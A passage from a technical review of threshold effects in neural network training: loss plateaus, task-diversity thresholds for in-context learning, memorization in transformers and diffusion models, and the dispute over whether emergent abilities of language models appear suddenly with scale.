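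The hard part is therefore finding the right inputs, not calculating their parity. When each output depended on 8 of the 16 inputs, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the bias it converged in under 1,000. In a second task, longer inputs made the plateau longer, but the bias cut it to about 100 steps regardless of input length. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also finds, in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, that shorter sequences and repetition in the data speed up this kind of learning.

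Baherwani and colleagues note that their language models are all small and that the abilities are fairly basic. Larger models may learn more complex abilities differently.

### Why a plateau is not a phase

The natural order parameters for these changes are the share of attention on the right tokens and the overlap between the network's weights and the solution, which is $u/s$ in the two-weight network. Both take clearly different values before and after the drop, but they describe a point on the training path, not a phase in equilibrium. A magnet can be held at a fixed temperature until it settles, whereas training time can be held fixed only by stopping training. With $u_0=10^{-6}$, for example, the output at $t=5$ is about 0.02, and it would not stay there if training continued.

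The switch between two minima that Zhao describes requires a barrier between them. The two-weight network has no barrier, because its plateau lies near a saddle point from which the loss falls all the way to the solution. Other plateaus do involve a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks, for example, needed training noise to escape their plateau.

We can distinguish the two cases by giving the weights a small push. If we raise both weights of the two-weight network from 0.001 to 0.01, the remaining wait at the start falls from 6.9 to 4.6. In a valley, the network would slide back, so the push would make little difference. Waiting times also help distinguish the cases. Escape over a high barrier depends on chance, so runs that continue from the same checkpoint with different data orders should escape at widely different times. Near a saddle point, they should escape at similar times,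 provided the noise is small compared with the progress already made. Barak and colleagues' results for sparse parity fit the saddle point better. The Pythia results don't settle the question, because each of the ten runs at a given size started from different weights.

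## Thresholds in the amount and diversity of data

A transformer can learn to solve linear regression tasks from examples in its input. Each task has a hidden list of weights $w$, and the input is a series of pairs $(x,y)$ in which $y$ equals $w\cdot x$ plus some noise. The network has to predict each $y$ from the pairs before it. If its training data contain only a few tasks, it can do well by identifying which one produced the pairs. If they contain enough tasks, it learns to solve regression problems in general, including ones whose weights it never trained on.

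Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the point where this changes. They drew pools of $M$ tasks with eight weights each and trained a separate network for each value of $M$, up to $2^{20}$ (about a million). Every training sequence used a task from the pool with fresh inputs and noise.

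They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The pool predictor takes an average of the tasks in the pool, weighted by how well each one fits the pairs so far:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. No other predictor has a lower expected training loss. Ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, ignores the pool and is the best predictor for new tasks.

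With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the pool predictor and failed on new tasks. With larger pools they moved towards ridge regression gradually, without a jump. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by raising the number of training sequences from 128 million to 512 million. For pools of $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks, the extra data pushed the predictions away from ridge regression. From $2^{15}$ tasks on, it pushed them closer, even though the pool predictor would have had a lower training loss. They inferred that the gradual change would become a jump with unlimited sequences per task. The curves cross much as Binder cumulants do, but they differ in the amount of training, not the size of the network.

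The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 weights respectively, or about 2,000 tasks per weight. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. A smaller transformer had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it.

### A version that can be solved

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, set out to explain these results with a network simple enough to calculate. Apart from one minor term, its prediction for a new input $x$ is

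$$\hat y=x^{\top}\,\Gamma\,\Big(\frac{d}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}y_i\,x_i\Big).$$

The sum over the $\ell$ examples is a rough estimate of the task's $d$ weights, and training adjusts the matrix $\Gamma$, which corrects this estimate. The measure of task generalization, $g$, is the error on new tasks minus the error on tasks from the pool.

Four quantities go to infinity together: the dimension $d$, the number of tasks $k$, the number of examples $\ell$ and the number of training sequences $n$. The ratios $\kappa=k/d$, $\alpha=\ell/d$ and $\tau=n/d^2$ stay fixed. In this limit $g$ still falls smoothly as $\kappa$ rises. A singularity appears only in a further limit, where $\alpha$ and $\tau$ also go to infinity while $c=\tau/\alpha$ stays fixed:

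$$g=\begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\left(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right)&\kappa<1\\[2mm]0&\kappa>1,\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance. This is a kink at $\kappa=1$ and not a jump, so the transition is continuous. Enlarging the problem at fixed ratios gives only a crossover. The prompt must also become long compared with the dimension.

A pool of $k$ tasks covers at most $k$ of the $d$ possible directions, so an average share $1-\kappa$ of a new task's squared length lies in directions the network never had to learn. Without noise, $g$ equals this share. The kink occurs at $k=d$ because the share reaches zero there.

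This also means the network memorizes in a weaker sense than a full transformer can. A single $d$ by $d$ matrix can favour the directions in the pool, but it cannot store thousands of tasks individually. With eight weights, $\kappa=1$ corresponds to eight tasks, about 2,000 times fewer than the threshold Raventós and colleagues measured. Both thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the dimension, but they probably have different causes.

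### Speed or capacity

One possible explanation for the threshold in full transformers is that the pool becomes too large to store. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this with a classification task. Each input lists 100 items, each with one of two labels, and then repeats one item without its label. The network can either copy the label from the list or memorize the labels of all $K$ items in the training data. A one-layer transformer memorized when $K$ was well below 10,000 and learned to copy when $K$ was well above it.

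In their theory, attention learns to copy while a separate part of the network memorizes. Copying improves at a rate proportional to $c_1/N$, where $N$ is the length of the list and $c_1$ is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label. As memorization succeeds, $c_1$ shrinks and copying stops improving. The network therefore learns to copy only if

$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}<2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\,dt,$$

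where $\beta_0$ is the initial strength of the attention to matching items. The right-hand side measures how long memorization takes. In separate experiments it grew like $K^{0.7}$, which implies a threshold proportional to $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the list raises the threshold about 2.7 times. The memorizing part could also store 50,000 items, five times the threshold, which rules out capacity as the cause in this network. Nguyen and Reddy leave open that capacity matters in others.

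Near the threshold, results were bimodal. Of about 250 runs with different seeds, most either learned to copy early or had not done so after 450,000 steps. In the theory, this split comes from variation in the starting value $\beta_0$, since raising it by 0.1 lowers the threshold by about 13%. A race between two parts of a network can therefore produce two clusters of results without two states of equal free energy. The range of $K$ with mixed outcomes would narrow in larger networks only if their starting values varied less.

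### Two critical diversities

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* finds that both speed and capacity matter. Its two-layer transformers read sequences from $K$ randomly chosen Markov chains, in which the next of ten possible states depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorizes them without ever forming an induction head. With more, it first forms an induction head, which also works on new chains, and later switches to memorization unless $K$ exceeds a second threshold of about 7,000.

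Two interventions support the claim that learning speed sets the first threshold. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing what the network could represent, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization, by giving the network the identity of the chain in its input, raised the threshold tenfold. Results across 64 seeds at $K=94$ were again bimodal.

The second threshold is less certain, because no finite run can show that the network will never memorize. The estimate of 7,000 is extrapolated from the time the network spends generalizing before it memorizes, which grew roughly like $1/(7000-K)^2$. By that formula, the time at $K=6{,}300$ is 25 times as long as at $K=3{,}500$. Another extrapolation, from the share of chains that the network eventually memorizes, puts the threshold at about 5,000. A reduced model of the memorizing circuit supports the explanation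 that limited capacity causes the threshold. The model's threshold rose steeply with the size of the vector that identifies a chain, and fell tenfold when the part that decodes this vector had one fewer layer.

### Whether longer training moves the threshold

The result between the two critical diversities depends on when training stops, as does the critical training fraction in grokking. Longer runs would raise the diversity threshold.

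Raventós and colleagues checked for undertraining by training their smaller transformer for 2 million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold stayed in the same place. Below it, the network's predictions first approached those of ridge regression and later moved away. The turning point came at a step proportional to $M^{0.47}$ for pools of up to $M = 2^{10}$ tasks. If that relation had continued, quadrupling the training time would have been enough for networks trained on pools 19 times as large to start moving away too. Instead, networks with larger pools kept approaching ridge regression until the end. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of undertraining, though the learning rate also fell towards the end of each run, which slows any late change.

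Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reached a different conclusion. In their simplest task, the network sees coloured balls drawn from one of $M$ urns and predicts the next colour. Even with many urns, its predictions kept moving slowly towards those of a memorizing predictor. They model the network as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. After $t$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

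$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{\,1-a}\,\Delta L(M)-C(M).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, $C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity, and $\gamma$ and $a$ are constants. With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well across pool sizes and training times.

The first term grows without limit during training and the second stays fixed, so memorization eventually dominates whenever $\Delta L$ is positive. The time this takes grows faster than linearly with $M$, and could become practically infinite for pools so large that the two predictors barely differ. On this account, the threshold is a contour of equal training time, whereas the capacity limit at $K\approx7{,}000$ would be a fixed boundary. The two accounts therefore imply different outcomes for unlimited training on a large but finite pool.

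Raventós and colleagues' finding that the threshold did not move with more training does not settle this. If the time to memorize grew like $M^2$, four times as much training would only double the threshold, which is one step on their grid. If it grew faster, they might see no shift at all. The two sets of results also come partly from different tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the boundary as "crossover-like", but their formula implies that it sharpens as the pool grows. For large $C$, the weight on memorizing rises from 10% to 90% as the logarithm of the training time increases by about $4.39/((1-a)\,C)$. The penalty $C$ grows with the pool and plays the same role as the number of units in the two-state example. Measuring this width at several pool sizes would test the prediction.

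### Mixing ratios for learning facts

A language model's training data is mostly web text, with small amounts of material that is denser in facts, such as encyclopedias. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The mixing ratio $r$ is the biographies' share of the training data.

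Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mix, recalled almost nothing for $r$ up to 0.25 and began to improve steadily above 0.3. Models with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies in the mix, recalled almost nothing for $r$ up to 0.3 but recalled 80% of the facts at 0.4. The change also appeared in the validation loss, so it does not come from marking answers as right or wrong.

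Even after training on 512 billion tokens at $r=0.2$, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing, although each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. At $r=0.25$, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to higher ratios predicted. The threshold may therefore still move with training time, but much more slowly than the number of repetitions would suggest.

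Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. Suppose a model can store $S$ bits and its loss on web text falls like $S^{-a}$. One more bit about the web then lowers that loss by an amount proportional to $S^{-(a+1)}$, while one more bit about a biography is worth an amount proportional to $rp$, where $p$ is how often each fact appears within the biographies. Until the second gain exceeds the first, the best use of capacity is to learn no biographies at all. For small ratios, this gives

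$$r_{\text{threshold}}\propto\frac{1}{p\,S^{\,a+1}}.$$

When they varied how often individual biographies appeared, the threshold frequency fell with model size with an exponent of 1.15, against a predicted 1.28.

The theory also implies that removing biographies can improve recall, because the remaining ones appear more often. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when it trained on the full set, but it reached 37% accuracy when it trained on half of the biographies and 40% with 56% of them. With 62.5%, accuracy was almost zero again.

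Yet this theory predicts a steep ramp, not a jump. As $r$ rises past the threshold, the best allocation gradually moves capacity from web text to biographies. If storing all the biographies takes a share $h$ of the capacity, then $r/(1-r)$ must grow by a factor of $(1-h)^{-(a+1)}$ between storing the first fact and storing the last. With $a=0.283$, the value fitted to their models, that factor is 2.4 for $h=0.5$ and 1.013 for $h=0.01$. The ramp becomes a jump only in the limit as $h$ approaches zero. The two sweeps cannot show this narrowing because they differ in both the number of biographies and the spacing of $r$.

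### Copying in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. A network that minimized its training loss exactly would produce only copies of its training images, so a useful model must stop short of that minimum. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes denoising networks trained on 1 to 100,000 photographs of faces. As the number of training images increased, the networks became worse at denoising those images and better at denoising new faces. Signs of this change appeared at about 1,000 images.

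The number of training images needed to prevent copying depends heavily on the length of training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on 128 to 32,768 images of faces and counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Good images appeared after about 100,000 steps regardless of the size of the dataset, while copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image. By these figures, the threshold is about 330 images for a run of 100,000 steps and about 3,300 for a run of a million. The delay was still proportional to the number of images when every step used the whole dataset, so it does not arise because networks with larger datasets see each image less often.

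When time was measured in steps per training image, the curves for the share of copies, each divided by its final value, coincided for different dataset sizes. The change does not sharpen as the dataset grows, so it is a crossover. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, also found a delay proportional to dataset size on small colour images, and call the transition gradual. Once copying began, it increased more slowly with larger datasets, which is the opposite of sharpening.

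Bonnaire and colleagues also describe a second threshold, above which the network has too few parameters to reproduce its training set however long it trains. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, study this kind of limit by comparing the training losses of an ideal memorizing model and an ideal generalizing one. The model size at which the two losses are equal predicted where trained networks switched between generalizing and memorizing, which resembles a first-order transition.

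*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) also leaves out training time. It places the boundary between memorizing and generalizing where the logarithm of the number of training images equals the information that a noisy image carries about the original. With fewer training images, the noisy image is enough to identify which one it came from. This information increases as the model removes noise, so a model can go from generalizing to memorizing while it generates a single image.

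A critical dataset size means little without the model size and the training budget. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), the share of generated samples that were new rose from 34% at 512 training images to 100% at 1,024 for one network, and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. The paper acknowledges that the location of the threshold partly reflects its fixed training budget. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) gives two critical dataset sizes for each of two networks trained on photographs of churches: 1,000 and 8,000 images for the smaller network, and 4,000 and 16,000 for the larger. The ratio between the two sizes falls from 8 to 4, which could mean that the transition sharpens as the model grows, but two networks are too few to tell.

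### Order parameters and sharpening

| Source | Order parameter | Effect of longer training on the threshold | Sharpening with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Distance from ridge regression's predictions | No shift at four times the length | Inferred from more sequences per task, not from larger networks |
| Lu and colleagues | Error on new tasks minus error on pool tasks | Not applicable, since the theory uses the fully trained network | Calculated: a kink, if the prompt also grows relative to the dimension |
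| Nguyen and Reddy | Accuracy on new items | Copying can later give way to memorization | Bimodal runs, which do not establish sharpening |
| *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* | Strength of the induction head (first threshold) | Memorization spreads to larger pools, up to the second threshold | Bimodal runs at the first threshold; the second is an extrapolation |
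| Wurgaft and colleagues | Relative distance from the two ideal predictors | Threshold keeps rising | Implied by the formula |
| Gu and colleagues | Share of facts recalled | Little effect at low mixing ratios | Implied by the theory if the facts take up a shrinking share of capacity |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | Share of generated images that are copies | Threshold rises in proportion, until capacity limits it | None in steps per training image |

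## Abilities that appear with model scale

Researchers who vary the size of the model instead of the amount of data usually have only one run at each size, because the largest models are expensive to train. Much of the argument over emergent abilities is about what one can conclude from the resulting curve.

### The original examples

Wei and colleagues collected examples from five families of language models in which scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture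 or training objective was the cause. But PaLM, a later Google model of the same general type, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, while GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion) did not score above chance on those tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data or architecture.

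The best-known example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, often quoted as 1, 8 and 80% accuracy at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. These figures come from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which also gives an accuracy below 1% for any model with fewer than 6 billion parameters. GPT-3 has no 6-billion-parameter model, and it is unclear whether these figures include the one with 6.7 billion. The underlying test, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used 2,000 problems for each task and counted only exact answers. That paper reports accuracy below 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which is consistent with the 8% figure.

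The hockey-stick shape that Ganguli and colleagues describe depends on the graph's logarithmic axis for model size. If the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored just under 1%, accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points per extra billion parameters up to 13 billion, and by 0.44 after that, so the curve gets flatter on a linear axis. Their program-writing example is similar, with the share of working programs rising nearly in proportion to model size, from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

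### The effect of exact-match scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the expected score is $p^{10}$:

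| Probability $p$ for each token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

On a 100-question test, a model with $p=0.5$ would most likely get none right, even though half of its tokens are correct. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range.

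To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the parameter count $N$. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score is then

$$\text{accuracy}(N)=\exp\!\left[-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}\right],$$

where $a$ and $c$ are positive constants. This formula fits the GPT-3 figures surprisingly well. Accuracies of 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion correspond to total losses on the answer of 2.5 and 0.22, which gives $a\approx0.94$. The same curve then predicts 0.9% at 6.7 billion parameters and 0.002% at 2.7 billion, which would almost certainly show up as zero in a test of 2,000 problems. A smooth curve can thus account for all three of the figures that people cite as evidence of a jump.

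In this model, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis for $N$ without changing its shape. With $a=0.94$, the rise from 10% to 90% takes a 27-fold increase in $N$, whether the answer has three tokens or three hundred. Because longer answers don't make the rise narrower, the change is a crossover.

The formula doesn't explain why the loss on additions should fall almost in inverse proportion to model size, much faster than the average loss on text does. It also doesn't explain how accuracy depends on the length of the numbers. If GPT-3 got every digit right with the same probability, its 80% accuracy on three-digit sums would imply about 75% on four-digit sums. It got only about 25%, so its accuracy per digit must be lower on longer sums.

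Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same GPT-3 outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. Edit distance improved gradually with model size, while exact match jumped. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. But they could query only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the two largest. Four points are too few to tell a smooth curve from a jump.

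They also looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench and found that over 92% appeared under just two metrics. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice grade of 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Finally, they made small image networks seem to acquire an ability suddenly by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff.

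Wei and colleagues had considered the same objection a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They thought the explanation was incomplete because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tasks, where there are no partly correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the multiple-choice grade is itself a step function. This applies to each question, but a test score averages over hundreds or thousands of them. If the answer to each question changes from wrong to right at a different model size, the average rises gradually, so a steep rise requires many answers to change at similar sizes. The objection is therefore more convincing for arithmetic than for MMLU.

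A steep exact-match curve is thus poor evidence that a model's outputs change suddenly with scale. Such changes may still occur, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they do not rule out emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford's AI institute, HAI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Exact match is still a valid measure, since someone who needs the sum of two numbers has little use for an answer with one wrong digit.

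### A threshold in pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots test scores against pretraining loss (the average loss on the training text) instead of model size. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested their checkpoints on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems.

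The model with 1.5 billion parameters got past the threshold after enough training, while separate models with 6 billion parameters were still close to chance after 250 billion tokens. This is evidence against a threshold in model size itself. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

They also tested whether the threshold depends on the metric. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, improved earlier. But this score, for which lower is better, can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. If four options are correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has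 an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% has an average of 0.75.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to argue that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappear under a continuous metric. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model scored better than chance on this metric, which would mean that the jumps did not disappear. But they had to guess how the published scores were normalized.

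The result looks more like a kink than a jump, since scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. Even the kink is uncertain, because a smooth curve that starts very flat would look much the same. MMLU has 14,042 questions and C-Eval, as Du and colleagues used it, has 1,346, so the standard errors at chance are about 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. An earlier rise smaller than that would not show up at a single checkpoint. For the maths problems, they report only exact match, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection still applies.

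Loss is also an awkward control variable because it results from training, and researchers cannot set it directly. Its value depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other model families. Many of the points are checkpoints from the same three runs, so the curves mix the effect of scale with changes during training.

### Differences between seeds

All of this evidence comes from one run per configuration. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained small transformers with 200 seeds at each size. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer in reverse order, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the networks became wider or deeper, the most common result jumped from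 low to high accuracy. But the share of runs with accuracy above 20% rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs, except between two and three layers.

The most common result can jump even when the mean changes gradually. Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful runs score 90%. If the chance of success rises from 48% to 52%, the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%, while the mean rises only from 43% to 47%.

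A scaling curve with one run per size can be even more misleading. Suppose five model sizes have success probabilities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Then 57% of such curves will show a single switch from failure to success, which can fall between any two adjacent sizes. These curves would appear to show a threshold, although the probability rises by the same amount at every step.

The results still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer, so exact-match scoring does not explain the clusters. This counts against the view that continuous metrics always remove the jump. It counts equally against the view that networks can learn an ability only once they reach the size where a published curve rises sharply, because some smaller networks had learned it.

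They looked for the same pattern in language models. Training many from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on different mixes of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 runs for each mix, although an appendix gives 20 for the mixes used with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

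With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%, below the chance level of 25%, because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above chance. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The MMLU loss at the 10% mix was also bimodal. Zhao and colleagues tested for this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. Results drawn from a single-peaked distribution would be this far away less than once in 1,000 tries.

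The dip test supports separate clusters but not a phase transition. The runs also share most of their initial weights, so they show how models relearn to answer multiple-choice questions, not how they first learn to. The multiple-choice format also may not cause the threshold that Du and colleagues found. They point out that performance on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts, improved from the start.

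The effect of size is less clear than the effect of the data mix. With 10% MMLU questions, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about chance or better. But that model trained for five passes through the data, and the smaller model trained for two. Longer training might have moved some of the smaller model's failed runs into the other cluster, since differences in when runs learn can look like a threshold in size.

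In another task, networks learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary. On sentences where the two rules give different results, most three-layer networks scored around 70%. Six-layer networks applied a single rule more consistently, with most scoring 100% by using the correct rule and some scoring 0% by using the simpler one.

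### Minimum capacity

Zhao and colleagues also found a change that was abrupt across the whole set of runs. In the addition task, the smallest networks all failed, and a cluster of successful runs first appeared at two attention heads per layer or at three layers. They interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a typical scaling curve would not jump at this minimum. The exact depth is uncertain because an appendix lists two-layer networks among the most clearly bimodal ones. The result is clearer in a related counting task, where one-layer networks handled the lengths they had trained on almost perfectly, but none, however wide, could handle longer sequences.

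*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) makes a similar argument about a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage. The result does show that an ability can be out of reach below some size, whatever the metric. But layers come in whole numbers, so one cannot ask whether the change from one depth to the next is continuous. The limit also applies to small networks on particular tasks, and it would explain a jump in a large language model only if the task needed about as many layers as the models near the jump have.

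### Why a discontinuity in scale is hard to define

Finite-size scaling needs a control variable and a separate measure of the system's size. In a scaling curve, model size is the control variable, so some other quantity has to go to infinity, such as the length of the numbers in an addition task. One could then test whether, as the numbers get longer, the rise in performance requires a smaller and smaller increase in model size, measured as a ratio. In the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, this ratio stays the same. None of the experiments on emergent abilities described here measures whether it changes.

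"Size" is also ambiguous, because depth, width and learning rate all change along the GPT-3 family and may not have the same effect. In the counting task of Zhao and colleagues, making networks wider at fixed depth lowered average accuracy over some range before raising it again, while making them deeper raised it. Average accuracy dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded; the successful runs continued to improve.

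There is no agreed order parameter either. Exact match, the probability of the correct option and the share of successful seeds can give different answers. BIG-Bench detects jumps automatically with a score that divides the total rise by the typical change between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared change). This score depends heavily on how many small models are in the family. For GPT-3's accuracies of 1, 8 and 80% alone, it is about 1.5, lower than the 2 given to three points on a straight line. Adding five small models with zero accuracy makes the typical change zero and the score infinite.

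Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (they estimate about a million), and some of them will show a jump by chance.

### What an adequate experiment would need

A better experiment would use one architecture with a fixed rule for how depth, width and learning rate change with size. The sizes would have to be close together around the suspected threshold, for example 20% apart instead of the thirteenfold gap at the top of the GPT-3 family. The experiment would train many seeds from scratch at each size, because estimating a success probability near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs. It would also continue some runs for several times as long to find out whether the failed ones were only slow.

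For each run, researchers would report exact match and a continuous measure with a known chance level, and they would publish the full distribution of results across seeds. They would repeat the experiment on harder versions of the task to test whether the rise sharpens. If the rise spans the same factor in model size at every difficulty, it would be a crossover. If the factor shrinks towards one as difficulty increases, that would suggest a transition, and if the results across seeds also stay in two separate clusters, that would suggest the transition is first-order.

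Such a study is feasible for small networks. The addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, for example, took about 3,000 runs of up to six hours each on a single processor. It is not feasible for models the size of GPT-3, so conclusions about large models will have to come from small ones or from shortcuts such as resetting a layer.

### Where the dispute stands

Surveys still disagree about these abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as abrupt and hard to predict from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) gives Wei and colleagues' definition but says the suddenness is contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a third position, that apparently emergent abilities result from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. This position concerns where the abilities come from, so it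 is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden rise.

Ganguli and colleagues thought that a larger model's average loss could be predicted but its specific abilities could not. Later results suggest ways to make more specific forecasts. For arithmetic, the loss on the answer may show progress long before exact match does. Du and colleagues' results allow predictions from pretraining loss within one model family, but only once some model has passed the threshold. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. Even if both forecasts were perfect, the outcome of a single run at the largest size would remain uncertain.

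## What people mean by emergence

Two researchers can agree on every score of every model and still disagree about whether an ability is emergent, because the word has several senses. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey that ranges from physics to sociology, discusses thirteen characteristics that people associate with the word and leaves open which of them imply which others. Six senses matter for neural networks:

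- Smaller models lack an ability and larger models have it.
- An ability improves suddenly as models grow.
- Nobody could have predicted an ability from the results of smaller models.
- A model has an ability that nobody explicitly trained it to have.
- In physics, a few large-scale variables describe a system well enough that the details of its parts no longer matter.
- In philosophy, facts about a whole are hard to derive from facts about its parts (weak emergence), or impossible to derive even in principle (strong emergence).

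### Four claims in one paper

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They also make three claims that do not follow from this definition. They conclude that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities, they describe scores that stay near chance up to a threshold and then rise, and they add that the abilities are also unpredictable because training does not explicitly include the tasks.

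The definition only makes sense for a stated range of sizes. A network with ten weights can do almost nothing, so nearly every ability of a language model is absent at some size. Wei and colleagues also count techniques as emergent if they help only larger models. For example, training a model to write out its intermediate steps improves eight-digit addition only from about 40 million parameters upwards, which is less than 1/4,000 the size of the largest GPT-3 model. The threshold depends on the type of model. Extra training on tasks phrased as instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but other researchers soon used a similar method successfully on smaller models with a different architecture.

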